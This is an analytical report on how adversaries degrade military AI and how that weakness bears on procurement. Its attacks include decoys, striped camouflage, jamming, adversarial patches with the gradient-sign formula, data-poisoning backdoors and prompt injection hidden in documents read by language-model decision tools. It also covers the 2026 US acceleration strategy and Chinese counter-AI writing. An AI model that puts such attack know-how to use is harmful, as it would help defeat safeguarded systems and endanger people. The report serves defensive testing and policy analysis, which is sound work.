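# Vulnerability of military AI to adversary countermeasures, and its effect on procurement

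## What militaries buy, how opponents degrade it and how it is tested

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, steer drones and missiles, and sort information for commanders. Much of it is built with machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from examples that developers supply. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make such software fail, such as parking an inflatable launcher in a field, jamming a drone's radio link with noise, or planting false pictures where a developer will collect them. Countermeasures concern buyers because a system can do well on a test range where nobody is trying to defeat it, and an army may own thousands of copies before anyone tries.

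Militaries faced enemy countermeasures long before AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, compares the problem with the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. Their lesson is that speed matters in noticing that a device no longer works, withdrawing it and issuing another. Armed forces have often bought equipment that they knew an enemy could eventually defeat. A known weakness therefore does not settle whether to buy a system, but it does affect how many to buy, how soon, and after which tests.

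### Three kinds of military AI

Recognition models locate and label objects in images from cameras, infrared imagers or radars. For each object, the model returns a position, a label such as "tank", and a score for the strength of the match. The results depend on the sensor and the training images.

Steering software moves a vehicle or a weapon. Janes describes a US Navy test of Hivemind, Shield AI's piloting software, aboard a target drone that imitates anti-ship cruise missiles. Such software needs a position, usually from satellite navigation signals, and often a radio link to an operator. Some attack drones add a recognition model for terminal guidance, which lets onboard software steer the last stretch of the flight without an operator. The drone doesn't need the radio link during that stretch, but it does need a camera view that the opponent has not degraded.

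Decision tools sort reports, images and intercepted signals, and propose targets or plans. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war on Iran (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg has since made Maven an official programme and pushed every branch of the US military to adopt it, according to Air Force Times. Such tools depend on networks, incoming data and the officers who check their output.

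### Training conditions and field conditions

A learned model is reliable only on inputs like those on which developers trained and tested it. This limit comes from training, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as running a model through many examples and correcting it after each wrong output. The corrections change the model's parameters, which in computer vision can number in the hundreds of millions and mostly have no plain meaning. An engineer can measure how often the model is right but cannot tell from the parameters what it has learned. If every training photograph of a tank was taken in summer, the model may have learned to identify tanks by green foliage as much as by the gun barrel.

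A developer's test can overstate a model's accuracy in the field because it usually measures accuracy on familiar scenes. If a model labels familiar scenes correctly with probability *a* and unfamiliar scenes with probability *b*, and a share *q* of the scenes in the field is unfamiliar, its field accuracy is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. If *a* is 95%, *b* is 25% and half the scenes are unfamiliar, field accuracy is 60%. Weather and terrain partly determine *q*, and an enemy can increase it with paint.

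The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing for the US Air Force, describes failures that can occur without enemy action. A model without training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. Dirt on a lens or an update to a sensor's software can change the data enough to affect the model. Models cannot reliably detect when an input differs from their training data, so they may fail without warning.

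Russian forces in Ukraine have tried to confuse AI drones by painting military vehicles in vivid stripes, as the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) described in June 2026. A person would still recognise the vehicles, but Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explained that the paint makes them look less like the images in the training set. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, since the Ukrainians can retrain on thousands of pictures of striped trucks and the Russians can then repaint. This is his expert judgement about how the paint works, and he gave no count of drones that missed. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted a month later that remote operators still flew the battlefield drones, which limits how much the stripes could achieve for now.

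People misread scenes too, and a fair comparison with machines should count those errors. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) opens with a story in which tanks' vision software mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so the crews shoot at their own side. The story is based on a real event, but the real tanks had no such software. Machines also make errors that no person would make. In one experiment the paper describes, rotating a revolver in the picture caused a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

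A US Air Force example from 2021 involved an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the test in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then looked for several missiles, using data from another sensor almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it reported 90% confidence in its answers.

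The 90% was the confidence score the program gave its own answers, not an earlier test result that it failed to repeat. An officer who took the score at face value would expect ten errors in a hundred answers and get about seventy-five. Simpson blamed the training data. According to the report, better data are hard to find because, while carmakers can photograph pedestrians from every side, few people can do that with Russian or Chinese missiles. The evidence is thin because the general gave round figures, no published test supports them, and no opponent took part. It does show how much a change of viewing angle can affect a result, and an enemy can often create a comparable change.

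### What opponents attack

Opponents can most easily interfere with the scene in front of the sensor, because they often control it already. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that militaries most want to use machines in areas the enemy holds or contests, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what a camera records.

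Decoys cause false alarms and camouflage causes misses, and making a model less vulnerable to one tends to make it more vulnerable to the other. Testers measure these errors with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that the model finds. If a valley holds 20 launchers and 60 decoys, and a model marks 18 launchers and 45 decoys, its recall is 90% and its precision is 29% (18 out of 63). Requiring a stronger match before each alarm would exclude some of the decoys, but also the launchers under the best camouflage nets. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting suits large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

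A decoy maker needs to know which sensors the enemy flies, but very little about the software behind them. Defense One (2025) found that Chinese firms already sell full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts, and camouflage that covers radar, infrared and visible light together. Each additional sensor a decoy must fool raises its price, but the money goes on materials rather than research into the enemy's model.

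Computed attacks require more knowledge. The military example is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a recognition model miss or misread an object. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extra knowledge helps, using a small network that sorted a public set of tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. They altered the photographs by a standard method that calculates how the model's error *L* changes with each pixel of a picture *x*, then moves every pixel a small step *ε* in the direction that increases the error: *x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*). An attacker needs either the defender's model or a substitute to do this calculation.

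| What the attacker has | Defender's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The defender's exact model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Keeping the model completely secret therefore gained the defender only ten percentage points. An attacker without access does have more work to do, because it must collect and label its own pictures and train a substitute model.

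The National Academies found that attacks which need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against defended Air Force systems. Attackers probably won't get that access, but according to the same chapter, patterns computed on one model often work on another. Getting the pattern in front of the drone's camera looks like the bigger obstacle. The experiment above changed pixels inside a computer, whereas an army has to print or paint the pattern and cannot choose the drone's distance or angle. A specialist interviewed for *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, by the camouflage maker Saab, called such effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world". For hiding objects, Zhang and colleagues judged the threat to Pentagon systems smaller than academic work implies, because simpler tricks are often cheaper and work better.

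Jamming blocks the signals an AI system relies on without altering the model itself. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies of a drone's control link or satellite receiver. False navigation signals can also make the receiver calculate a wrong position. The opponent has to know the frequencies, which it can often learn by listening, and must transmit with enough power from close enough to overwhelm the real signal. Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can block them nearby. Covering a whole front takes many larger transmitters, each of which reveals its position when it transmits. A jammer can be reused after defeating a drone, so the cost per drone defeated falls with use.

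Data poisoning starts earlier, when the opponent plants false or altered material where developers will collect training data. The opponent must know or guess where they collect it. Planting the material is easy if they use open collections, but may otherwise require a break-in. The National Academies single out backdoors, in which the planted examples teach the model a wrong response to some trigger, perhaps a particular marking. The model performs normally until the trigger appears, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. Retraining on battlefield data gives the enemy another chance to poison the model, because the enemy stages part of what the sensors record.

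Decision tools increasingly include language models, which are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, an adversary hides text in material that the model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The adversary needs to know little more than that a language model will process the document. Writing the text takes almost no effort, but getting it into the documents that the model processes may be difficult.

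Breaking into the computers takes skilled people, time and a flaw in a network or a supplier's code. For an intruder with that access, tampering with the software around a model is often more practical than a computed attack on the model itself, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). Zhang and colleagues add that an intruder who can alter sensor data inside a military network can also do more destructive things there.

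### Where a purchase can reveal the weakness

In principle, an American weapons purchase starts with a written requirement, followed by a prototype, developmental and operational tests, a production decision and then years of updates. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has several purchasing routes, and the faster ones shorten or merge these stages.

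Weaknesses are cheapest to fix while the weapon's requirements are being written. The National Academies note that Air Force testing follows requirements, so testers will catch an attack that pushes performance below the required level. But if the requirement is to recognise 90% of vehicles, with no mention of decoys or jamming, the test won't cover those attacks. Adding them to the requirement takes some argument and makes the design more expensive. Testers could supply the wording if they joined early, but *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that early involvement and similar good practices were largely missing from policy for the two procurement routes that receive most of the weapons money. The requirements process itself is new, having replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides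 Change Log*.

With a prototype, the developer can still change a radio or add an infrared camera, and a failure means redesigning only a few units. Simple trials against a jammer or a net can begin at this stage. The contract matters as much as the hardware because it can determine how much of the model testers get to examine. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells test organisations to work for contract terms that give them the training data, the model and the training methods. Without those terms, a buyer's own testers may be able to study the model only through its inputs and outputs.

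Developmental tests check whether the design meets its specifications, and contractors run many of them. Testers usually score a recognition model on data held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar scenes, because the held-back pictures normally come from the same source as the rest. The National Academies want a well-funded red team, people assigned to attack the system as an enemy would, to start looking for flaws in borrowed code at this stage. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets the rules for testing against intrusion. Fixing a flaw found at this stage takes new data and retraining, which delays delivery. The Department of Defense guidebook concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input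 can alter the output.

Operational tests put the system in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops and a resisting opponent. The Department of Defense manual requires a separate set of test data that developers never receive, including examples unlike the training data. Its rules for testing survivability and lethality also call for using data poisoning, evasion and other techniques against AI. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, is responsible for the manual and reports that operational tests routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes. The manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures mature.

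Flaws found in operational testing are already expensive to fix. According to GAO, the Pentagon has traditionally run the first operational test on weapons from low-rate production, the small early batches. By then, the government owns weapons that need rework, and a production line is running.

Militaries should wait for test results before deciding to produce a system in quantity, but they sometimes don't. The Air Force approved production of its T-7 training jet in April 2026, although most developmental testing will run until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Neither the T-7 nor the Army's augmented-reality headset is an AI weapon, but the headset shows what can happen when problems are discovered late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the Army acquired nearly 10,000 of the first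 two versions, which fell short of soldiers' needs even without enemy interference and will go into storage. GAO calls this pattern "fail slow" and contrasts it with the practice of companies that hold back their largest spending until a basic version has been shown to work.

How quickly a weakness can be fixed after delivery depends largely on whether it is in software or hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that distributing a software update takes hours and training personnel takes weeks, while the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. Fixing a weak radio in thousands of drones is harder, because somebody has to open each one. Retraining a model makes it slightly different from the one that passed the tests, so the Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria for testing again after fielding. Models that resist attack better also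 tend to perform worse on ordinary inputs, according to the National Academies, and defences built against known attacks do not stop new ones.

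## The 2026 US military AI strategy: buying under competitive pressure

Red-teaming, operational trials and retests after each update take time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US military on 9 January 2026 that it has little to spare. His six-page memorandum, issued as the Department of War's (2026) artificial intelligence strategy, orders every part of the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and redesign its work around it. Officials call the memorandum the AI Acceleration Strategy.

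### The January strategy

Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and an "AI arms race". He asserts that the United States already leads, and he names no rival in the public text. He concludes that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend, but Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk. He also does not mention jamming, decoys or planted data, although the classified annex may cover them.

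Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to set the new tempo. Each has a single accountable leader and reports progress every month.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, to keep ahead of opponents who use AI |
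| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence by changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Swarm Forge and Ender's Foundry both involve an opponent, so they could expose a weakness before the Pentagon buys in quantity. How much they expose will depend on how hard the opponent tries, and the way projects are scored doesn't encourage tough opposition. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to rank AI projects "by speed and impact", and to measure how quickly they deploy, how much people use them and what they add to a mission. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage counts only measure how often people log in. A measure of mission impact might register a system's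 collapse under jamming, but only if somebody jams it during the exercise.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to" test and evaluation, certification and contracting, among other things. This could mean removing whatever delays a test, such as the queue for a range, or it could mean that the test itself is the blocker. In his speech on the strategy, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, barriers to testing and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", which is ambiguous in the same way.

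On either reading, the board has wide powers. It cannot waive the federal law that requires major weapons programmes to complete an initial operational test before full-rate production, but small drones and software tools can fall outside that law. The board could probably waive many of the requirements for separate test data, criteria on retesting after updates, and attacks with poisoned data, because these come from a Pentagon manual. Congress also set requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act that programme managers must meet however fast they move. Courtney discusses these alongside the strategy in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for such managers.

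Hegseth wants suppliers and the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems on the market, within 30 days of public release. This is the strategy's most specific target, and he makes it a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. The target does not forbid testing during the 30 days, but the Pentagon's test manual does not yet cover generative AI, so the shortest deadline applies to the systems with the least settled test methods. Each new model also needs its own checks, because a new version may be vulnerable to prompt injection even if the previous one resisted it.

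Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that hurried evaluation defeats the purpose of the target, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has worked out how it fails. They consider the non-statutory barriers "long overdue for removal" and credit the strategy with much of the progress. But they object that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most secret networks to eight without a matching increase in people and facilities to evaluate the models. Hegseth had also cut the staff of DOT&E, the independent testing office, in 2025.

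### The presidential memorandum and the July deadline

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, but the document also contains more about testing than Hegseth's strategy does. One of its four "pillars" is assurance (the others are adoption, adaptation and accountability). Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would cover an enemy using jamming or paint to interfere with the AI. Trump also ordered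 standard methods for testing AI and baseline security practices, both within 120 days, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds one.

The same 120 days, which ran out on 3 October, applied to the review of procurement rules meant to bring in the newest models quickly. The faster buying rules therefore did not have to wait for the test methods. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum gives no office responsibility for assurance and directs no money to it. This is partly right. Trump assigned the writing of test methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. He did not say who would run the tests. (Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day target to this memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's.)

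The first check on the January strategy was due in July, when the intended users of each of the seven projects were to give an initial demonstration. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed the deadline and has not said where the projects stand. Their August commentary is the only source for this, and the Pentagon's silence is weak evidence of a missed deadline. Hegseth asked for the demonstrations to be given to the deputy secretary and the under secretary and did not promise to publish anything, so some may have taken place in private. Either way, no results are public, so a buyer elsewhere in the government could not find out how Swarm Forge's ideas fared against a resisting opponent from the public record.

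### The budget request and Congress

The spending plans are much larger than anything Congress has approved. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) seeks $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", including defence against enemy drones, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The department says this would triple its spending on drones and counter-drone technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists a further $58.5 billion for AI and joint command networks. This includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure, and $6.8 billion to integrate AI into platforms and daily work.

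One small organisation shows how abrupt the increase would be. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for drones and other autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with about $225 million, as Trimble, in *Debrief*, reported. The request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. (It appears to overlap heavily with the drone-dominance figure, so the two should not be added together.)

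Most of this money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The administration sought $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence request this way. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) found in August that three of the four defence committees had published bills, none of which included the reconciliation money. The largest loss it listed was the autonomous warfare group's $54.6 billion. In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the reconciliation package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

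The committees offered far less through the ordinary budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has $1 billion for the group, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* has an additional $3 billion. Both are committee bills, and neither was law when the Senate version came out in November. By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, which Forecast International noted made the outcome even more uncertain.

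If the shortfall means that money for a large drone purchase will not arrive for another year, a six-month trial in the meantime would not delay the purchase. The January strategy's case for urgency is strongest for what the Pentagon can already fund, such as language models and software updates.

### What China's military has been asking for

Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Trump's gives evidence of how fast rivals are moving, though some evidence exists for China. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analyzed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model and read a large share themselves, focusing on command, sensing and targeting.

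The PLA wants software that combines satellite, radar and video data to find targets, sonar recognition for hunting submarines, and decision tools to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. In one request, it sought the ability to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. In several notices concerning countermeasures, it asked for software to spot camouflaged people, algorithms to counteract jamming, and AI tools to interfere with satellite communications. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also lists drone swarms and uncrewed combat vehicles, drawing on the same researchers' wider analysis.

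Most of the requests involve small sums and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think many are for prototypes or trial purchases, from which the PLA may not expect much success. If so, the PLA is moving fast at the stage where failure is least expensive. Fielding systems quickly in large numbers is different, although it also involves short deadlines. The notices are a poor guide to how much China spends, because they leave out classified purchases and the study gives no totals. They also don't show whether any of the products worked or were adopted by the PLA.

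### How rivalry can reduce care

The competitive pressure is partly a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both can end up worse off even though neither planned to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive because recognition software that protects a base from drones can also steer a drone into a base, and outsiders cannot tell from a satellite photograph which version an army has installed.

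The Chinese notices show how the cycle can run, with each side reacting reasonably to the other and both speeding up as a result. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA emphasises AI that would offset American strengths at sea and in space. They recommend that the United States treat China's short deadlines as a reason to reform its own purchasing.

The security dilemma explains why rivals buy more, but not why they would test less. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a more useful model for that, drawn from the study of advanced AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has skill *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster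 that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake only by taking less care than the leader, by slightly more than Δ. If *s* is the leader's level of care and *e* is the enmity between the teams, winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader takes exactly that much care (or full care, if Δ/*e* exceeds 1), because more would invite the follower to overtake and less would add risk for no gain. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster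 is 60%. If enmity rises to 1 with no change in either team's technology, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

More surprisingly, teams can take fewer precautions when they know how skilled they and their rivals are. Suppose enmity is 1 and two teams are each equally likely to have any skill level between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a precaution level of 0.5. If both know everything, the winner's precaution level averages one third, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to almost nothing. Adding a third team when no team knows any skill level also lowers precaution to one third.

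On this model, Hegseth's premises are in tension. He writes that the United States leads, but a larger lead lets the leader take more care. Haste follows only if the lead is small or if a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

The model also fits weapons purchasing poorly in other ways. It has one race, one winner and a disaster that affects everyone, whereas armies buy drones year after year and a fragile drone mostly hurts the army that bought it. Being first to field a system also gives little advantage if the enemy can jam it. A military should therefore have more reason to be careful than the teams in the model. Its officials may not, if they get credit for delivering a system that fails years later under someone else. The January strategy's monthly reports on deployment speed strengthen the incentive to put delivery first.

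Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objects to the idea of an AI arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually define an arms race as rivals raising military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that US defence research on AI received about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, which does not suggest a rapid build-up. AI is also a general-purpose technology that armies use for many things, so it makes little sense to count it like battleships.

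The 2027 request weakens the point about spending, since $58.5 billion is nearly 4% of $1.5 trillion, even if that figure includes command networks as well as AI. But Congress has not agreed to most of the increase, and there is no Chinese total to compare it with. I expect that the public evidence still does not meet Scharre's definition. His warning does not depend on the definition, because he thought the mere perception of a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

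### When a test is worth the delay

Delay does military harm, and a case for testing has to account for it. Troops who wait for a better drone fight with a worse one or with none. Countermeasures also shorten a system's useful life. If an enemy will need a year to defeat a new recognition model, six months of testing may use up half of that year. Some weaknesses appear only in use, as when Russian crews began painting stripes on their trucks, so an army that fields a system sooner starts learning about them sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the problems that US operations exposed in 2026.

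An invented example shows how to weigh such costs against a test. A system costs 60, in whatever unit the buyer likes. It is worth 100 if it is robust and 20 if it is fragile, meaning that the enemy has a countermeasure that works. The buyer gains 40 in the first case and loses 40 in the second. If the chance of fragility is 40%, buying untested yields on average:

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = 8

If a perfect test is available at a cost of 2, the buyer purchases the system only if it passes. The expected value is then 0.6 × 40 − 2 = 22, minus any loss from delay. Testing is the better choice as long as that loss is below 14, which is the expected loss from a bad purchase (0.4 × 40 = 16) minus the price of the test.

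The loss of 14 is an average over both outcomes, a robust system and a useless one. The buyer may lose nothing by waiting for a useless system. If delay reduces value only when the system is robust, the buyer could lose up to 23 of the robust system's 100 in value and still do better by testing.

Fear of a rival affects the estimate of that loss. Suppose the buyer would lose 50 by not having the system if a crisis came during the delay. An official who puts the chance of such a crisis at 10% expects to lose 5, so testing yields 17 and is better than buying untested. An official who puts it at 40% expects to lose 20, so testing yields only 2 and buying at once is better. The second official is right if the 40% is right. But the estimate rests on intelligence about a secretive rival, and an official who already believes the two sides are in a race will tend to guess high.

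A stronger rival should also raise the estimated chance that a system is fragile, because an opponent able to exploit a few months' delay can probably find countermeasures too. Chinese military writers have discussed deceiving enemy AI with decoys and false data. If the chance of fragility rises from 40% to 50%, the average payoff from buying untested falls to zero, and testing first is better until the loss from delay reaches 18. In his memorandum, Hegseth treats the rival only as a reason to hurry.

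Real tests miss some fragile systems and reject some robust ones. The table keeps the original 40% chance of fragility and the price of 2, and adds invented error rates for two kinds of test.

| Test | Fragile systems caught | Robust systems rejected | Yield before delay | Testing pays while delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 22 | 14 |
| Trial against a determined opponent | 75% | 10% | 15.6 | 7.6 |
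| Range test with no opponent | 30% | 10% | 8.4 | 0.4 |

A range test with no opponent is barely worth running, even if it takes almost no time, because a pass lowers the chance that the system is fragile only from 40% to 34%. People who want to skip such a test have a reasonable case, but the remedy is a better test. Even the better test would justify only about half as much delay as a perfect one.

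The sum leaves out two options that favour testing. Developers can often repair a weakness found in testing, making some of the fragile systems robust. A buyer can also field a small batch while trials continue, which reduces the loss from waiting without committing the full 60.

The 30-day target is a problem because it allows the same time for checks on very different purchases. A model that drafts office letters does little harm when it fails, and the Pentagon can replace it in an afternoon, so it may not need a full month of checks. When the same model helps to choose targets, a failure can kill the wrong people, and a hostile government has a strong reason to cause one. Longer testing could be worth the delay for that use, even if the competitive pressure is real.

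## China's plans to deceive military AI with decoys and false data

Chinese officers have also written about the pressure to adopt AI quickly. A 2020 commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, compared it to a prisoner's dilemma in which armies adopt AI before anyone can guarantee that it is robust, because no great power dares to fall behind. The commentary added that algorithms built on large data sets remain vulnerable to poisoned data. By May 2025 the newspaper was publishing advice on how to exploit such weaknesses in an enemy's AI.

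### Attacks on data, algorithms and computing power

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a PLA Daily article on "counter-AI warfare". The article divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once.

Attacks on data mostly alter what the enemy's sensors record. Coatings and emitters can give a vehicle another vehicle's signature, the pattern of radar echoes, heat and shape that sensors use to identify it. Some emitters imitate the vibration of a different engine. Attacks on data also include poisoning it with junk or corrupted examples.

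Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's weak spots with logic tricks and specially crafted inputs. One idea is to disrupt the "reward", the score that some systems learn to maximise, so that they waste time on useless searches. That could work on a system that is still learning, but most recognition models stop learning before deployment. PLA analysts also suggest studying how an enemy's algorithms reach decisions, then manoeuvring in ways that do not fit the patterns those algorithms learned in training.

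"Hard-kill" attacks on computing power use missiles or cyberattacks against data centres and network links, while "soft-kill" attacks flood the area with electromagnetic noise meant to tie up the enemy's computers. The noise could plausibly overload a system that tracks every transmitter it detects. But a drone's camera model does roughly the same amount of calculation on every frame, so noise would do more harm to the drone's radio link than to its recognition software.

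Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter on Chinese military writing, also found a PLA Daily article from that month calling for "anti-AI warfare" on the grounds that the United States would rely heavily on AI in a future war. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist quoted in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), thinks the PLA is moving quickly toward this kind of warfare. He cited the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan for a conflict over Taiwan as "wake-up calls". If he is right, the PLA is preparing countermeasures against systems that the Pentagon is still buying.

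The newspaper articles show what Chinese officers are discussing, but they are not orders. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight with AI. A few reports of training, however, show that some units have begun to practise these ideas. Defense One found that in August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to tell decoys from real targets.

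### The exercise at Zhurihe

One report describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on the opposing Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. Blue had begun moving its guns to avoid return fire when exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

The Red commander said afterwards that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets. Firing at them used up Blue's ammunition and revealed where its guns were.

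The exercise is fairly good evidence of intent, because an army that sets up such a trap and then has its commander explain it probably wants other units to copy him. It is much weaker evidence that the trap would work on a foreign army. Umpires decide the casualties in an exercise, and Defense One's account does not give the date, the number of decoys or a description of Blue's software. Officers without any AI might have fired at the same decoys. Red and Blue also belonged to the same army, so Red could have known what Blue's sensors would respond to, whereas it would have to guess when facing an American unit. A military also has less reason to publicise exercises in which the decoys failed.

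Chinese companies sell much of what a commander would need to carry out such a deception. Defense One lists inflatable radar vehicles advertised by JX Gauss, as well as Yangzhou Spark's camouflage nets, stealth coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors and signature simulators. Chengdu M&S Electronics offers equipment that generates false radar targets and replays recorded enemy signals. RealAI sells software that automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model. The software is designed for defense, but an attacker could also learn from it. The catalogues show that these products exist, but not that the PLA has bought them in quantity or that they work on a modern sensor.

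### Tyres on Russian bombers

Evidence from real wars should be better than evidence from exercises, and the best-known wartime case is Russian. A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. DroneXL (2024) reported that Russia later put up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle. Nobody disputes that the tyres were there, but their purpose and effect are less certain.

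The explanation for the tyres began as an inference by journalists. The War Zone argued in *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that find their target by matching images. The Russian channel that published the photograph did not say what the tyres were for. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the same outlet had already suggested, also by inference, that Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of its ships black for a similar reason.

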